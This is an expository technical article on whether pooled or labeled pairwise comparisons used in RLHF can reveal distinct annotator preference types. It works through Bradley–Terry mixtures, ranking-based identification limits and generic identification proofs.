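# Identifying Distinct Preference Types from Pairwise Human Comparisons

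## What does it mean to identify preference types?

Companies train chatbots partly on human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many thousands of these picks to train the model. Annotators often disagree, and some of the disagreement may come from groups of people who want different things. Identifying preference types means using the picks to work out whether such groups exist, how large each one is and what each one wants. Economists and statisticians studied the same problem long before chatbots, in data on travel, shopping and voting.

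If 60% of annotators choose a detailed answer over a short answer to the same question, the developer can't tell from that figure alone whether there are two groups. Every annotator might lean slightly toward detail but choose a bit erratically, picking the detailed answer six times in ten. Alternatively, 60% might always want detail and 40% always want brevity, or half might pick detail 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, which also averages to 60%. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks a similar question in economics, namely whether inconsistent choices come from error in pursuing one preference or from pursuing several.

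The developer's next step depends on why annotators disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, recommend averaging the disagreement away if it is noise and personalizing the model if the split is lasting. They also consider annotators who have no preference and choose only because they have to, in which case it makes sense to ask further questions. For a lasting split, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, train one language model per group and give a method for merging them into a single model that minimizes the worst-served group's loss.

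### How RLHF turns comparisons into one utility function

Annotators often mark their choice on a graded scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale, but that training still used only which response won. A reward model, usually a neural network, then learns to score each response, with higher scores for responses that tend to win. Finally, the language model is trained to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

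The link between the numbers and the picks is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It gives the probability that a person chooses response A over response B as

P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

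Here u(A) is the utility of response A, which RLHF papers call its reward, and σ is the logistic function. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Inverting the formula gives the gap as the logarithm of the odds, so a 60% preference for the detailed answer corresponds to a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. One way to derive the model is to assume that each response's utility gets a random disturbance at the moment of choice and that the person picks the response with the higher total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this produces exactly the logistic formula when the disturbances have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail.

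The formula uses the same utility function u for everyone. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) point out that this is true of the whole family of logit models to which Bradley–Terry belongs. Under these models, two annotators who disagree can differ only in their random disturbances.

A single reward does not lead to a 60/40 compromise, either. Suppose the starting model gives the short and the detailed answer equally often. Under the usual objective, the best trained model multiplies those starting odds by e raised to the power of the utility gap divided by the penalty weight. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, describe 0.1 as a common default for that weight in direct preference optimization, a variant of RLHF that solves the same problem without a separate reward model. A gap of 0.41 then turns even odds into odds of about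 58 to 1, and the trained model gives the detailed answer 98% of the time. If every annotator leans toward detail, that is a good outcome. It is a poor one if 40% of them firmly want short answers. (When several groups stand behind the data, the fitted reward is a kind of average over them, though not the average of their utilities, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows.)

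### Types, shares and distributions of taste

A preference type is a group of people who share one utility function. Its members still choose with some noise, so two people of the same type can answer the same question differently. A population is a set of types together with their shares, the fraction of people who belong to each, and the shares sum to one. If each type follows its own Bradley–Terry model, then a randomly chosen annotator picks A over B with probability

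P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k σ(u_k(A) − u_k(B)),

where π_k is the share of type k and u_k its utility function. This is a latent class model: a choice model with a finite number of types that nobody observes directly. In the third story above, both shares are one half, and the utility gap in favour of detail is about 2.20 for one type and −0.85 for the other.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates a population of this kind, with 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group prefers concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical answers of 40 to 60 words, with 80 to 85% consistency inside each group. Together they make 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. The researchers know the number of groups and their sizes because they set them in the program, but with human annotators even the number of groups is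 uncertain.

People may also vary by degrees, with no clean groups at all. Describe each response by a feature vector x, a list of measured attributes such as relevance, informativeness and style, and let a person's utility be θ·x, where the taste coefficients θ record how much weight that person puts on each attribute. If θ varies across people with density f, the choice probability becomes

P(A over B) = ∫ σ(θ·(x(A) − x(B))) f(θ) dθ.

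Economists call this mixed logit, or random coefficients logit. When f puts all its weight on a few points, mixed logit becomes a latent class model with utilities linear in the features. As Imai and colleagues recount, Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. It is so flexible that a good fit does not show that the fitted distribution of tastes is the true one, since another distribution might have fitted just as well.

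### Unlimited data and finite data

Identification concerns what an analyst could learn from unlimited data. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines it by assuming that the analyst knows the exact probability of every possible survey answer. The population is identified if only one set of shares and utilities yields those probabilities. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the same condition to the taste distribution in mixed logit, requiring that any two different distributions give different choice probabilities for at least one menu of responses. Estimating the population from a finite sample is a separate problem.

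The opening case shows why identifying groups is a separate problem from estimating a percentage precisely. With 100 annotators, a 60% result has a margin of error from about 50% to 70%. With 10,000 annotators, the range narrows to 59% to 61%. The developer still can't tell whether there are two groups, because all the explanations predict exactly 60%. This is a failure of identification, so paying for more annotators to answer the same question won't fix it.

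Asking more questions might help. The first case is a population with only one type and a third response, a technical answer, which beats the detailed one 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 for detailed over short and about 2.33 for technical over detailed. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply along the chain, so technical should beat short with odds of 3.5, or 78% of the time, even if no annotator saw that pair. More generally, a comparison graph has a dot for each response and a line between any two that annotators compared. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins any two dots, Fang and colleagues report that the comparisons identify all the utilities of a single type once the analyst fixes the zero point of the scale.

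The same three responses show how pooled data can reveal a mixture. As before, two equally common types choose the detailed response over the short one 90% and 30% of the time, but now they choose the technical response over the detailed one 50% and 90% of the time. The pooled figures are again 60% and 70%, from which the logistic formula predicts that people will choose technical over short 78% of the time. But the two types do so 90% and 79% of the time, which averages to 85%. An analyst who trusts the formula could conclude from this mismatch that one type isn't enough. That conclusion depends heavily on the formula being right, since a single type whose noise follows a different pattern could also produce a mismatch. Even if the conclusion is right, it falls far short of recovering the two types.

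Even for one type, identification does not guarantee a usable estimate. If a response wins every comparison in the sample, its best-fitting utility is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Lester Ford, which states that a finite, unique estimate exists exactly when, for every division of the responses into two sets, some response in each set has beaten some response in the other. A connected graph fails this condition if one set wins every comparison with the other, but larger samples or a mild penalty on extreme utilities usually fix the problem.

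### Ambiguities that do no harm, and some that do

Only differences in utility enter the formula, so adding 5 to every utility of one type changes no probability. Analysts remove this ambiguity by convention, for instance by making each type's utilities sum to zero. In RLHF, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no edge in the comparison graph connects responses to different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that a different constant can then be added for each prompt without changing any preference probability. A neural reward model's scores can still be compared across prompts, but those comparisons depend on how the network generalizes from one prompt to another. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that they are meaningful only where similar training comparisons connect the items or their features.

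The names of the types are arbitrary as well. The population is the same whether we call the detail-lovers type 1 and the brevity-lovers type 2 or the reverse. Statisticians call this label switching, and every definition of identification for mixtures allows it.

Neither ambiguity affects predictions about what a type will choose, but they limit what an analyst can say about welfare. Because the constant is free, comparison data cannot show that one type is better off with a given answer than another type is. Strength of preference is also hard to infer. Imai and colleagues multiply the utility gap by a sensitivity factor in the choice probability, and only the product of the two affects choices, so a type with a large gap may care a great deal or may simply answer consistently.

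Under these conventions, strict identification means that no two populations the model allows produce the same probabilities. Generic identification allows exceptions if they form a set of measure zero, like a line in a plane, so parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution would be an exception with probability zero. One exception is when two types have identical utilities. Any split between them, such as 50/50 or 90/10, then gives the same probabilities, so the data cannot determine each type's share.

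Zhang and colleagues call such exceptions pathological and suggest that one might assume them away in practice. This is reasonable for identification alone, unless there is some reason for real tastes to line up in the exceptional way. It is less reassuring for estimation, because a population of two types whose utilities differ only slightly is not an exception, yet the probabilities it produces are so close to those of other populations that telling the populations apart may require an enormous sample.

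### Three formats of data

So far the analyst has seen only pooled comparisons, which don't record which ones came from the same person. Each entry holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the preference information in such data amounts to one probability for each pair of responses that annotators compared, the probability that one is preferred to the other. Any conclusion about types drawn from pooled comparisons must therefore come from those probabilities.

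Grouped comparisons add a label for the annotator. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, works with entries of the form (i, j, n), which record annotator n's preference between outcomes i and j. With these labels, we can estimate how often the same annotator gives a particular pair of answers. Suppose each annotator answers two short-versus-detailed questions, and that a person's type governs both answers while the noise in them is independent. If everybody is of one type and picks detail 60% of the time, 36% of annotators will pick detail twice. If there are two equally common types, which pick detail 90% and 30% of the time, the figure is 45% (half of 81% plus half of 9%). Each question taken alone gives 60% in both cases, so we couldn't tell the cases apart without the annotator labels.

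In a ranking, one person orders three or more responses to the same prompt. The standard extension of Bradley–Terry here is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the person chooses the best response first, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three responses,

P(A, then B, then C) = e^(u(A)) / (e^(u(A)) + e^(u(B)) + e^(u(C))) × e^(u(B)) / (e^(u(B)) + e^(u(C))),

and a population of types gives the average of such expressions, weighted by the shares. Some surveys collect only the top choice from the menu, which is a partial ranking. Zhang and colleagues explain why a full ranking carries more information than the same number of loose pairs: a person who puts A above B and B above C has supplied two preferences that certainly belong to one type, whereas two pooled comparisons may come from different types. A developer who cuts the rankings into pairs and shuffles them throws that link away.

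The format of a developer's data is often fixed before anyone asks about types. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) observe in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that large preference datasets are often anonymous or hold too few comparisons per labeler to estimate each person's preferences separately.

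## What do pooled comparisons show if nothing is assumed about tastes?

Since pooled comparisons supply only one probability per pair, a prompt with n responses yields n(n−1)/2 numbers: three for three responses and 45 for ten. (The chance that B beats A is one minus the chance that A beats B, so it adds nothing.)

The logistic formula adds an assumption to these numbers by fixing how a type's choices on one pair relate to its choices on another. To see what the comparisons show without it, we can drop the formula and allow any preferences and any pattern of errors.

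### Different populations with the same percentages

A 50–50 result on one pair, like the 60% result earlier, fits very different populations. Every annotator may choose at random, or half may always pick A and half always B. People who choose at random won't mind which answer the model gives, but if there are two camps, either answer is wrong for half the users. He and Natenzon (2023) point out in *Moderate Utility* that both readings are standard, but in different fields. In econometrics, a pair probability is the proportion of consumers who prefer one option, whereas in psychology and experimental economics it describes how one person's choices vary.

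The same ambiguity arises with any number of responses. A population of people with firm rankings produces the same pair probabilities as a population of identical people who draw a fresh ranking before each comparison, with probabilities equal to each ranking's share of the first population. So a single type always fits pooled data if its members may err in any pattern, and pooled data can't prove that there are two types without some assumption about noise. Asking the same person again would help, but only if each answer is labeled with its annotator.

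Suppose, then, that there is no noise, and each annotator answers every question by a strict ranking of the responses. A type is now just a ranking, since the size of a utility gap no longer affects any choice. Even under this generous assumption, pooled comparisons aren't enough to identify the types.

Let A be a short answer, B a medium one and C a long one, and write ABC for the ranking that puts A first and C last. If half the annotators rank ABC and half rank CBA, each answer beats each of the others half the time. The same is true if half rank BAC and half rank CAB. But the two cases call for different decisions if a developer wants to spare everyone their least favourite answer. In the first case, the developer should choose the medium answer, which everyone ranks second. In the second, the medium answer is the least favourite of half the annotators, and the developer should choose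 the short answer, which everyone ranks second.

Pooled comparisons don't show which preferences go together in the same person. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a version of this for a model in which tastes vary by degrees and each person's utilities for the n responses come from a joint normal distribution. The correlations in that distribution describe, for instance, whether people who like the short answer also tend to like the medium one. With three or more responses, infinitely many such distributions give the same pair probabilities, even after the analyst fixes the zero point and scale of utility. For example, when the average utilities are all equal, every pair probability is one half, whatever the correlations are.

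### Counting rankings

There are n! ways to rank n responses. Three responses have six rankings and three pair probabilities, five have 120 rankings and ten probabilities, and ten have 3,628,800 rankings and 45 probabilities. The pair probabilities give too few equations to solve for the share of each ranking.

But the analyst may not need to consider every possible ranking. If we know in advance which rankings occur, a short argument from linear algebra gives the maximum number whose shares we can recover from pooled comparisons.

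Each ranking can be written as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry for each pair. The entry is 1 if the ranking puts the alphabetically earlier response higher, and 0 otherwise. For the pairs AB, AC and BC, the ranking ABC becomes (1, 1, 1), CBA becomes (0, 0, 0), BAC becomes (0, 1, 1) and CAB becomes (1, 0, 0). A population's pair probabilities are then the average of these rows, weighted by each ranking's share of the population, as Doignon and Rexhep (2015) explain in *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes*. We add a 1 to the end of each row to record that the shares sum to one. With n responses, each row then has n(n−1)/2 + 1 entries.

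If the list has more than n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings, their rows are linearly dependent, meaning that some set of weights, not all zero, makes the rows add up to a row of zeros. Because each row includes the extra 1, the weights sum to zero. If every ranking on the list has a positive share of the population, adding a small enough multiple of the weights to the shares gives different shares that are still positive, still sum to one, and produce exactly the same pair probabilities. So the pair probabilities can't identify the shares.

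Conversely, if the rows are linearly independent, the probabilities determine the shares. If two different sets of shares gave the same probabilities, the rows weighted by the differences between the shares would add up to zero, which linear independence rules out. Some lists reach the limit, since the possible vectors of pair probabilities fill a space of n(n−1)/2 dimensions.

Even when a list of rankings is short enough, the percentages may not determine the share of people who hold each ranking. For three responses the limit is four rankings, and the list ABC, CBA, BAC and CAB is within it. The rows for ABC and CBA add up to (1, 1, 1), and so do the rows for BAC and CAB, so we can replace one pair of rankings with the other without changing any percentage.

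The problem is worse when the comparisons come from many prompts with only two responses each. With m prompts, people can have 2^m different patterns of preference, but the pooled data contain only m numbers. By the same argument, the analyst can identify the shares of at most m + 1 patterns. For 20 prompts, that is 21 patterns out of 1,048,576.

### What the pair probabilities can rule out

Pooled pairs do rule some things out. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then at most 20% can lack one of those preferences, so at least 80% must rank A above B above C. In general,

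P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

If the data break this inequality by more than sampling error, no population of firm rankings produced them. For up to five responses, the only conditions are inequalities of this kind and the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Doignon and Rexhep's table lists 40 separate inequalities for five responses, 910 for six, 87,472 for seven and at least 488,602,996 for eight. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) mentions doubts that anyone will find a manageable set of conditions for every number of responses.

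Occasionally, pairwise results determine the share of annotators who hold each ranking. This happens if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. No single ranking can agree with more than two of these three results. The three probabilities sum to two, so every annotator must agree with exactly two of them, and only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do. Of these, only ABC puts A above C, so its share is one third, and the same reasoning gives one third for each of the others. This works only because the sum is the largest the inequality allows. If each probability were 60%, the shares would again be undetermined.

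### Larger menus help only partly

The analyst could also ask annotators to choose the best response from a menu of three or more, still without recording who chose what. With three responses, this is enough to recover the share of annotators who hold each ranking. The people who would choose B from {B, C} but not from {A, B, C} are exactly those who rank ABC, so their share is the probability of choosing B from the smaller menu minus the probability of choosing it from the larger one. If the annotators are half ABC and half CBA, half choose B from {B, C} and nobody chooses it from the full menu, so the difference is one half. If they are half BAC and half CAB, half choose B from each menu, and the difference is zero. Similar subtractions give the shares of the other five rankings.

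With four responses, two populations with different rankings can produce the same pooled comparisons, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1998. In a chatbot version of his example, A is a short correct answer, B is a long correct answer, C is a short flawed answer, and D is a long flawed answer. Everybody prefers a correct answer to a flawed one. In one population, half the people rank the answers ABCD from best to worst and half rank them BADC, so each person consistently prefers either short or long answers. In the other, half rank them ABDC and half BACD, so the people who want correct answers short want flawed answers long, perhaps because the mistake is then easier to find.

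These populations choose in the same proportions from every menu. If the menu includes a correct answer (A or B), people choose a correct one, so only their taste between A and B can matter. Otherwise, only their taste between C and D can matter. In each population, half the people prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D.

Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, retell the example with four groups of voters who rank transport policies. One group's share could be anything from 1/4 to 5/8 without changing the votes on any menu. They also prove that exchanges like Fishburn's are the only source of this ambiguity. An exchange swaps the lower parts of two rankings that agree on which k items are best but disagree on the order both within those k and among the rest. If two populations give the same choice probabilities on every menu, a finite series of such exchanges,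 each moving some share of people, turns one into the other.

Turansick (2021) proves that the data identify which rankings occur only when they also identify each ranking's share, so trying to learn only the rankings is no easier.

Chambers and Turansick (2025) show in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that a list of rankings can have at most (n−2)2^(n−1) + 2 entries if the analyst sees choices from every possible menu. The table compares this with the limit for pairs.

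| Responses | Possible rankings | Longest list, pairs only | Longest list, every menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 50 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 37 | 1,794 |

With five responses, the analyst must exclude at least 70 of the 120 possible rankings, and with nine, more than 99.5% of the possible rankings. For large n, each extra response roughly doubles the limit on allowed rankings but multiplies the number of possible rankings by the new n, so the fraction the analyst can allow shrinks towards zero. Seeing every menu is also a demanding requirement, since nine responses make 502 menus of two or more.

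The proof uses a diagram. Draw a dot for every set of responses, with the full set at the top and the empty set at the bottom, and an arrow from each set to every set that results from removing one response. A ranking is a path down the diagram: remove the favourite, then the next favourite, and so on. ABCD, for example, runs from {A, B, C, D} to {B, C, D}, {C, D}, {D} and the empty set. A population is then like traffic, with each person travelling down the path of their own ranking. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the choice probabilities from all menus tell us exactly how much traffic each arrow carries, and nothing more. (The subtraction that gave the share of ABC is a simple case.)

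In Fishburn's example, everyone reaches the set {C, D}. Half get there by removing A first and half by removing B first. Half then remove C and half remove D. The shares at each step don't show how many of the people who removed A first went on to remove C.

Adding one arrow from the bottom back to the top turns every ranking into a closed loop. The limit is the largest number of linearly independent loops. Because following arrows can take you from any dot to any other, this equals the number of arrows, minus the number of dots, plus one. There are 2^n dots. Each of the n responses belongs to 2^(n−1) sets and can be removed from each, so there are n2^(n−1) arrows plus the return arrow. The limit is therefore n2^(n−1) + 1 − 2^n + 1, which simplifies to (n−2)2^(n−1) + 2. In any longer list of rankings, the loops are linearly dependent, so the analyst can shift shares among the rankings without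 changing the traffic, just as with pairs.

Real populations may still contain only three types rather than thousands, but the analyst has to know which rankings to exclude before looking at the data.

### Assumptions that restore identification

Chambers and Turansick also show how to build identified lists, using a condition they call edge decomposability. In any selection from the list, at least one ranking must use an arrow that no other ranking in the selection uses. The traffic on that arrow gives the ranking's share. The analyst subtracts that ranking from the data, finds another with an arrow that no other remaining ranking uses, and repeats this until none are left. Lists of this kind can be as long as any identified list. The condition isn't necessary, though. Chambers and Turansick construct eight rankings of eight items in which every arrow in use carries two of the rankings,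 but solving the equations together still gives the shares.

Suppose the analyst allows three of Fishburn's four rankings, ABCD, BADC and ABDC, and assumes that nobody holds the fourth, BACD. Only people with the ranking BADC prefer B to A, so the fraction who prefer B to A is their share. Similarly, only people with the ranking ABCD prefer C to D, so the fraction who prefer C to D is theirs. Everyone else has the ranking ABDC.

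Pooled comparisons can also lead an analyst to infer the wrong types. Suppose half the population ranks four options ABDC and half ranks them BACD. In the data, half the people prefer B to A and half prefer C to D. The analyst concludes that half the population has the ranking BADC and half has ABCD, though nobody has either ranking. This answer is unique and fits the choices from every menu perfectly, so the analyst can't detect the error from the data.

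*Single-Crossing Random Utility Models* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, 2017) uses a more natural restriction, the single-crossing property. It holds if we can order the responses, say from short to long, and line people up so that once someone prefers the longer of two responses, everyone further along does too. Pairwise comparisons are then enough to identify the preference types.

Return to the short, medium and long answers, and suppose that 20% of annotators prefer A to B, 35% prefer A to C and 70% prefer B to C. Line the annotators up with those fondest of short answers at the front. The front 20% prefer A to B, the front 35% prefer A to C and the front 70% prefer B to C. The shares follow:

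- The first 20% have all three preferences and rank ABC.
- The next 15% have switched on A and B only, so they rank BAC.
- The next 35% have also switched on A and C, so they rank BCA.
- The last 30% have switched on every pair and rank CBA.

The method works for any number of responses. Each pair has one switching point, and the pair's probability gives that point's position in the line. The n(n−1)/2 switching points divide the line into at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 stretches. Each stretch is one type, and this maximum is also the most types that pairwise comparisons can identify. The analyst doesn't have to choose the rankings, because the order of the responses and the pair probabilities together determine them.

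Without single-crossing, other populations fit the same figures. In one, 35% rank the options BAC, 35% BCA, 20% CAB and 10% CBA, and nobody ranks them ABC. Single-crossing excludes this population because CAB people prefer A to B but not A to C, while BAC people prefer A to C but not A to B, so there is no way to line people up so that the preference switches only once on both pairs.

The data can sometimes refute single-crossing. With three responses, single-crossing requires the probability that A beats C to lie between the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C, as 35% lies between 20% and 70%. *Binary single-crossing random utility models* (Petri, 2023) derives the general conditions on pair data. But passing the test doesn't prove single-crossing, since the population with no ABC people also passes.

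### How plausible are the assumptions for AI responses?

Single-crossing is believable when the responses differ in one respect that people care about, such as when a developer writes the same answer at three lengths. It is much less believable for ordinary chatbot answers, which differ in several ways at once. When one pair of responses differs in length and another in tone, people switch once on each as we move along the line, so only three of the four combinations of preferences can occur. For example, if some annotators want short and formal answers, others short and casual ones, and others long and casual ones, then single-crossing implies that nobody wants long and formal ones, and it's hard to see why that would be true.

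Accuracy adds another dimension. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes a developer who must trade off fixing a factual error on one prompt against improving the style on another. If people differ in how they would make that trade-off, and differ separately in the length they like, their preferences can't all be placed on a single line.

Single-crossing also rules out majority cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. The person in the middle of the line has a consistent ranking and agrees with the majority on every pair, so the majority preferences can't form a cycle. An analyst who finds a clear cycle should therefore give up single-crossing. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) treats such cycles, called Condorcet paradoxes in social choice theory, as a possible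 limit on what reward models can represent. But cycles don't by themselves prevent identification. If the only rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, each puts a different response first, and Chambers and Turansick show that lists built this way are identified for any n.

Other assumptions from economics transfer poorly. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites a 2006 result by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer that choices between lotteries identify the distribution of tastes if everyone maximizes expected utility. That result doesn't apply to annotators, who compare texts with no probabilities attached. Assuming that everyone agrees on what counts as better doesn't solve the problem either. Sher, Fox and colleagues show in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices* that identification still fails when everyone prefers more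 of each good attribute. Fishburn's example already has such agreement, since all four types prefer correct answers to flawed ones.

Some rules select exactly one population for any data that a population of rankings could produce. Elchin Suleymanov proposed one such rule, branching independence, in 2024. In Fishburn's example, it treats the taste between A and B as independent of the taste between C and D, and gives each of the four rankings a share of one quarter. Caradonna and Turansick propose another, swap progressivity, which extends single-crossing to data that have no single-crossing explanation. With the responses ordered from short to long, it gives ABCD and BADC a share of one half each. For length, I expect most readers to find the steady tastes of ABCD and BADC more believable.

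 That belief comes from what we know about people, however, since both answers fit the choices from every menu equally well.

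## Can two or three logistic types be recovered from pooled comparisons?

Under the logistic formula, each type has one utility per response rather than a separate probability for each pair, which greatly narrows the possibilities. Pooled comparisons then identify almost every population of two types, provided that annotators compare at least five responses with one another. Whether they can identify three or more types is an open question. Many RLHF datasets have only two responses to each prompt, which is too few in either case.

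### Counting unknowns and equations

It helps to replace each utility u with a weight e^u, which is always positive. A type with weights a then chooses response i over response j with probability a_i/(a_i + a_j). If a second type has weights b, and the shares are p and 1 − p, each pair of responses gives one equation:

p · a_i/(a_i + a_j) + (1 − p) · b_i/(b_i + b_j) = η_ij,

where η_ij is the pooled probability that i beats j. The analyst knows every η_ij and wants to find a, b and p. Multiplying both sides by the denominators gives a polynomial equation, which contains only sums and products of the unknowns. The population is identified if the whole system has a single solution, apart from the copy in which the two types swap names.

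Each of the k types has a utility for each of the n responses. The analyst can set one utility per type to zero, which leaves k(n − 1) unknown utilities. There are also k − 1 unknown shares, since the last share follows from the others. That makes kn − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 equations, one for each pair of responses. For two or more types, 2k responses give k − 1 too few equations, while 2k + 1 responses give one more equation than unknowns. So two types need at least five responses (10 equations for 9 unknowns), three need seven (21 for 20) and ten need 21 (210 for 209).

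With too few equations, almost every population has infinitely many rivals. The earlier example with short, detailed and technical answers had two equally common types and three pooled percentages. Two types over three responses have five unknowns, so there must be other solutions. This is one of them, also with equal shares:

| | Detailed over short | Technical over detailed | Technical over short |
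|---|---|---|---|
| Original population, type 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Original population, type 2 | 30% | 90% | 79% |
| Rival population, type 1 | 80% | 45% | 76% |
| Rival population, type 2 | 40% | 95% | 93% |
| Pooled result for either population | 60% | 70% | 85% |

All four types obey the logistic formula, so the analyst can't use it to choose between the two populations.

### Why enough equations may still not be enough

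A system with at least as many equations as unknowns can still have several solutions. For example, x² = 4 is one equation in one unknown, but both 2 and −2 solve it. Adding another equation often removes the extra solutions, but not always. Here, adding x³ = 8 leaves only 2.

Different pairs may also give the same equation. Suppose annotators compare ten responses, and everyone is indifferent among all of them except A. Half the annotators choose A over any other response 90% of the time, and the other half do so 30% of the time. Of the 45 pairs, the 36 without A split evenly, and in each of the nine with A, A is chosen 60% of the time. Two equally common types that choose A 80% and 40% of the time would produce the same 45 results. The analyst therefore has only one informative percentage from which to infer the types, and adding more responses like the other nine wouldn't help.

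*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that pairwise comparisons never strictly identify two or more logistic types, however many items there are. The proof uses populations in which one item stands out and the rest are tied. Such exact ties are rare, so generic identification is still possible.

### How the proof works for two types

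Zhang and colleagues proved that two types are generically identified. The pooled probabilities for every pair among five or more responses determine both utility functions and the shares, except for a set of populations with measure zero. Tang (2020), in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*, had reached a similar conclusion for data that also include choices from larger menus, but that method doesn't work with pairs alone.

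The proof starts with five responses. Each possible population produces ten probabilities, one for each pair of responses, and these define a system of equations. Zhang and colleagues treat these systems as one family and ask how many solutions a typical member has. Apart from a few degenerate cases, every system has at least two solutions: the true population and the same population with the names of its two types swapped. The proof must then show that a typical system has no others.

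Algebraic geometry makes it possible to bound the number of solutions of a typical system in such a family by checking a single system. A particular system may have more solutions than a typical one, but it can't have fewer unless some solutions have gone to infinity. So if one system has exactly two solutions and none have gone to infinity, a typical system has at most two.

We have to count complex solutions, even though people's utilities are real numbers, and count each repeated solution as many times as it repeats. Counted this way, x² = c always has two solutions. If we counted only real solutions, it would have two when c is positive and none when c is negative, so we could infer little about other cases from one example.

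Zhang and colleagues use the equation (1 − tx)x = 0 to show how solutions can escape to infinity. When t is 0, the only solution is x = 0. For any other t there is a second solution, x = 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0. Someone who checked only t = 0 would wrongly conclude that the equation has one solution for a typical t.

To avoid this mistake, they compute a Gröbner basis, a standard way to rewrite polynomial equations without changing their solutions, much as elimination simplifies linear equations. The coefficients in the rewritten system are formulas that depend on the true population. If every formula that isn't identically zero is also nonzero at the chosen population, no solutions have disappeared there. In the small example, the coefficient t is zero exactly where the second solution disappears.

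They then choose a test population. One type, with a 30% share, gives the five responses weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The other type gives them weights of 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. The first response beats the second about 18% of the time (0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 1/9). Using Magma, a computer algebra program, they confirm that this population avoids the dangerous coefficients and that its equations have exactly two solutions. Magma uses exact fractions here, so it can't have missed a third solution because of rounding. This check settles the five-response case for almost every population.

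Responses beyond the fifth are easier to handle. Suppose the analyst has worked out each type's share and its weights for the first five responses. A sixth response adds two unknowns, its weight for each type, and five equations, one for each comparison with an earlier response. These equations contain the two new weights and their product. Combining them to cancel the product leaves linear equations, which almost always have a single solution. The same step works for each later response.

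The theorem assumes that there are exactly two types and that both follow the logistic formula. With five responses, there is only one spare equation to test these assumptions. With ten, there are 45 equations for 19 unknowns, so a poor fit is much easier to notice.

### Which populations does the theorem leave out?

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which identification fails for any number of responses. Half the annotators give A and B a weight of 4 and every other response a weight of 1. The other half give A and B a weight of 1/4 and the rest a weight of 1. In a rival population, half give A a weight of 4 and B a weight of 1/4, while the other half do the reverse. All the pooled probabilities are 50% in both populations. (Any number other than 1 could take the place of 4, so there are infinitely many such cases.)

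The difference would matter to a developer deciding whether to offer both A and B. In the first population, the people who like A also like B, so offering both doesn't help the people who dislike A. In the second, everyone likes one of the two. The pooled data look the same because each population consists of two opposite types in equal shares, so their preferences cancel.

The theorem allows exceptions of measure zero in the whole space of populations, and some simple assumptions restrict the population to a set that small. For example, populations with an exact 50/50 split have measure zero among all two-type populations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a typical one is identified, and the proof excludes them at the start. Zhang and colleagues separately prove generic identification when the analyst already knows that the shares are 70% and 30%, and say that the same procedure can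 check other known shares. Real groups are unlikely to split exactly in half, but researchers often choose equal groups for simulations, and they can't rely on the main theorem alone in those cases.

### Three or more types

*Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (Dhawan, Mao and Pananjady, 2023) gives a simple example with three types where recovery fails. The types are equally common and agree about every response except A and B. In one population, their utilities for A and B are (1, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 4). In the other, they are (2, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 4).

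The three types' utilities for A are 1, 2 and 3 in both populations, so A has the same pooled win rate in both against any response that all types value equally. The same holds for B, whose utilities are 2, 3 and 4. When annotators compare A with B directly, the utility gaps in favour of B are 0, 1 and 2 in both populations, so B wins about 70% of the time in each. Every pooled probability is the same in the two populations, although they pair the utilities for A and B differently.

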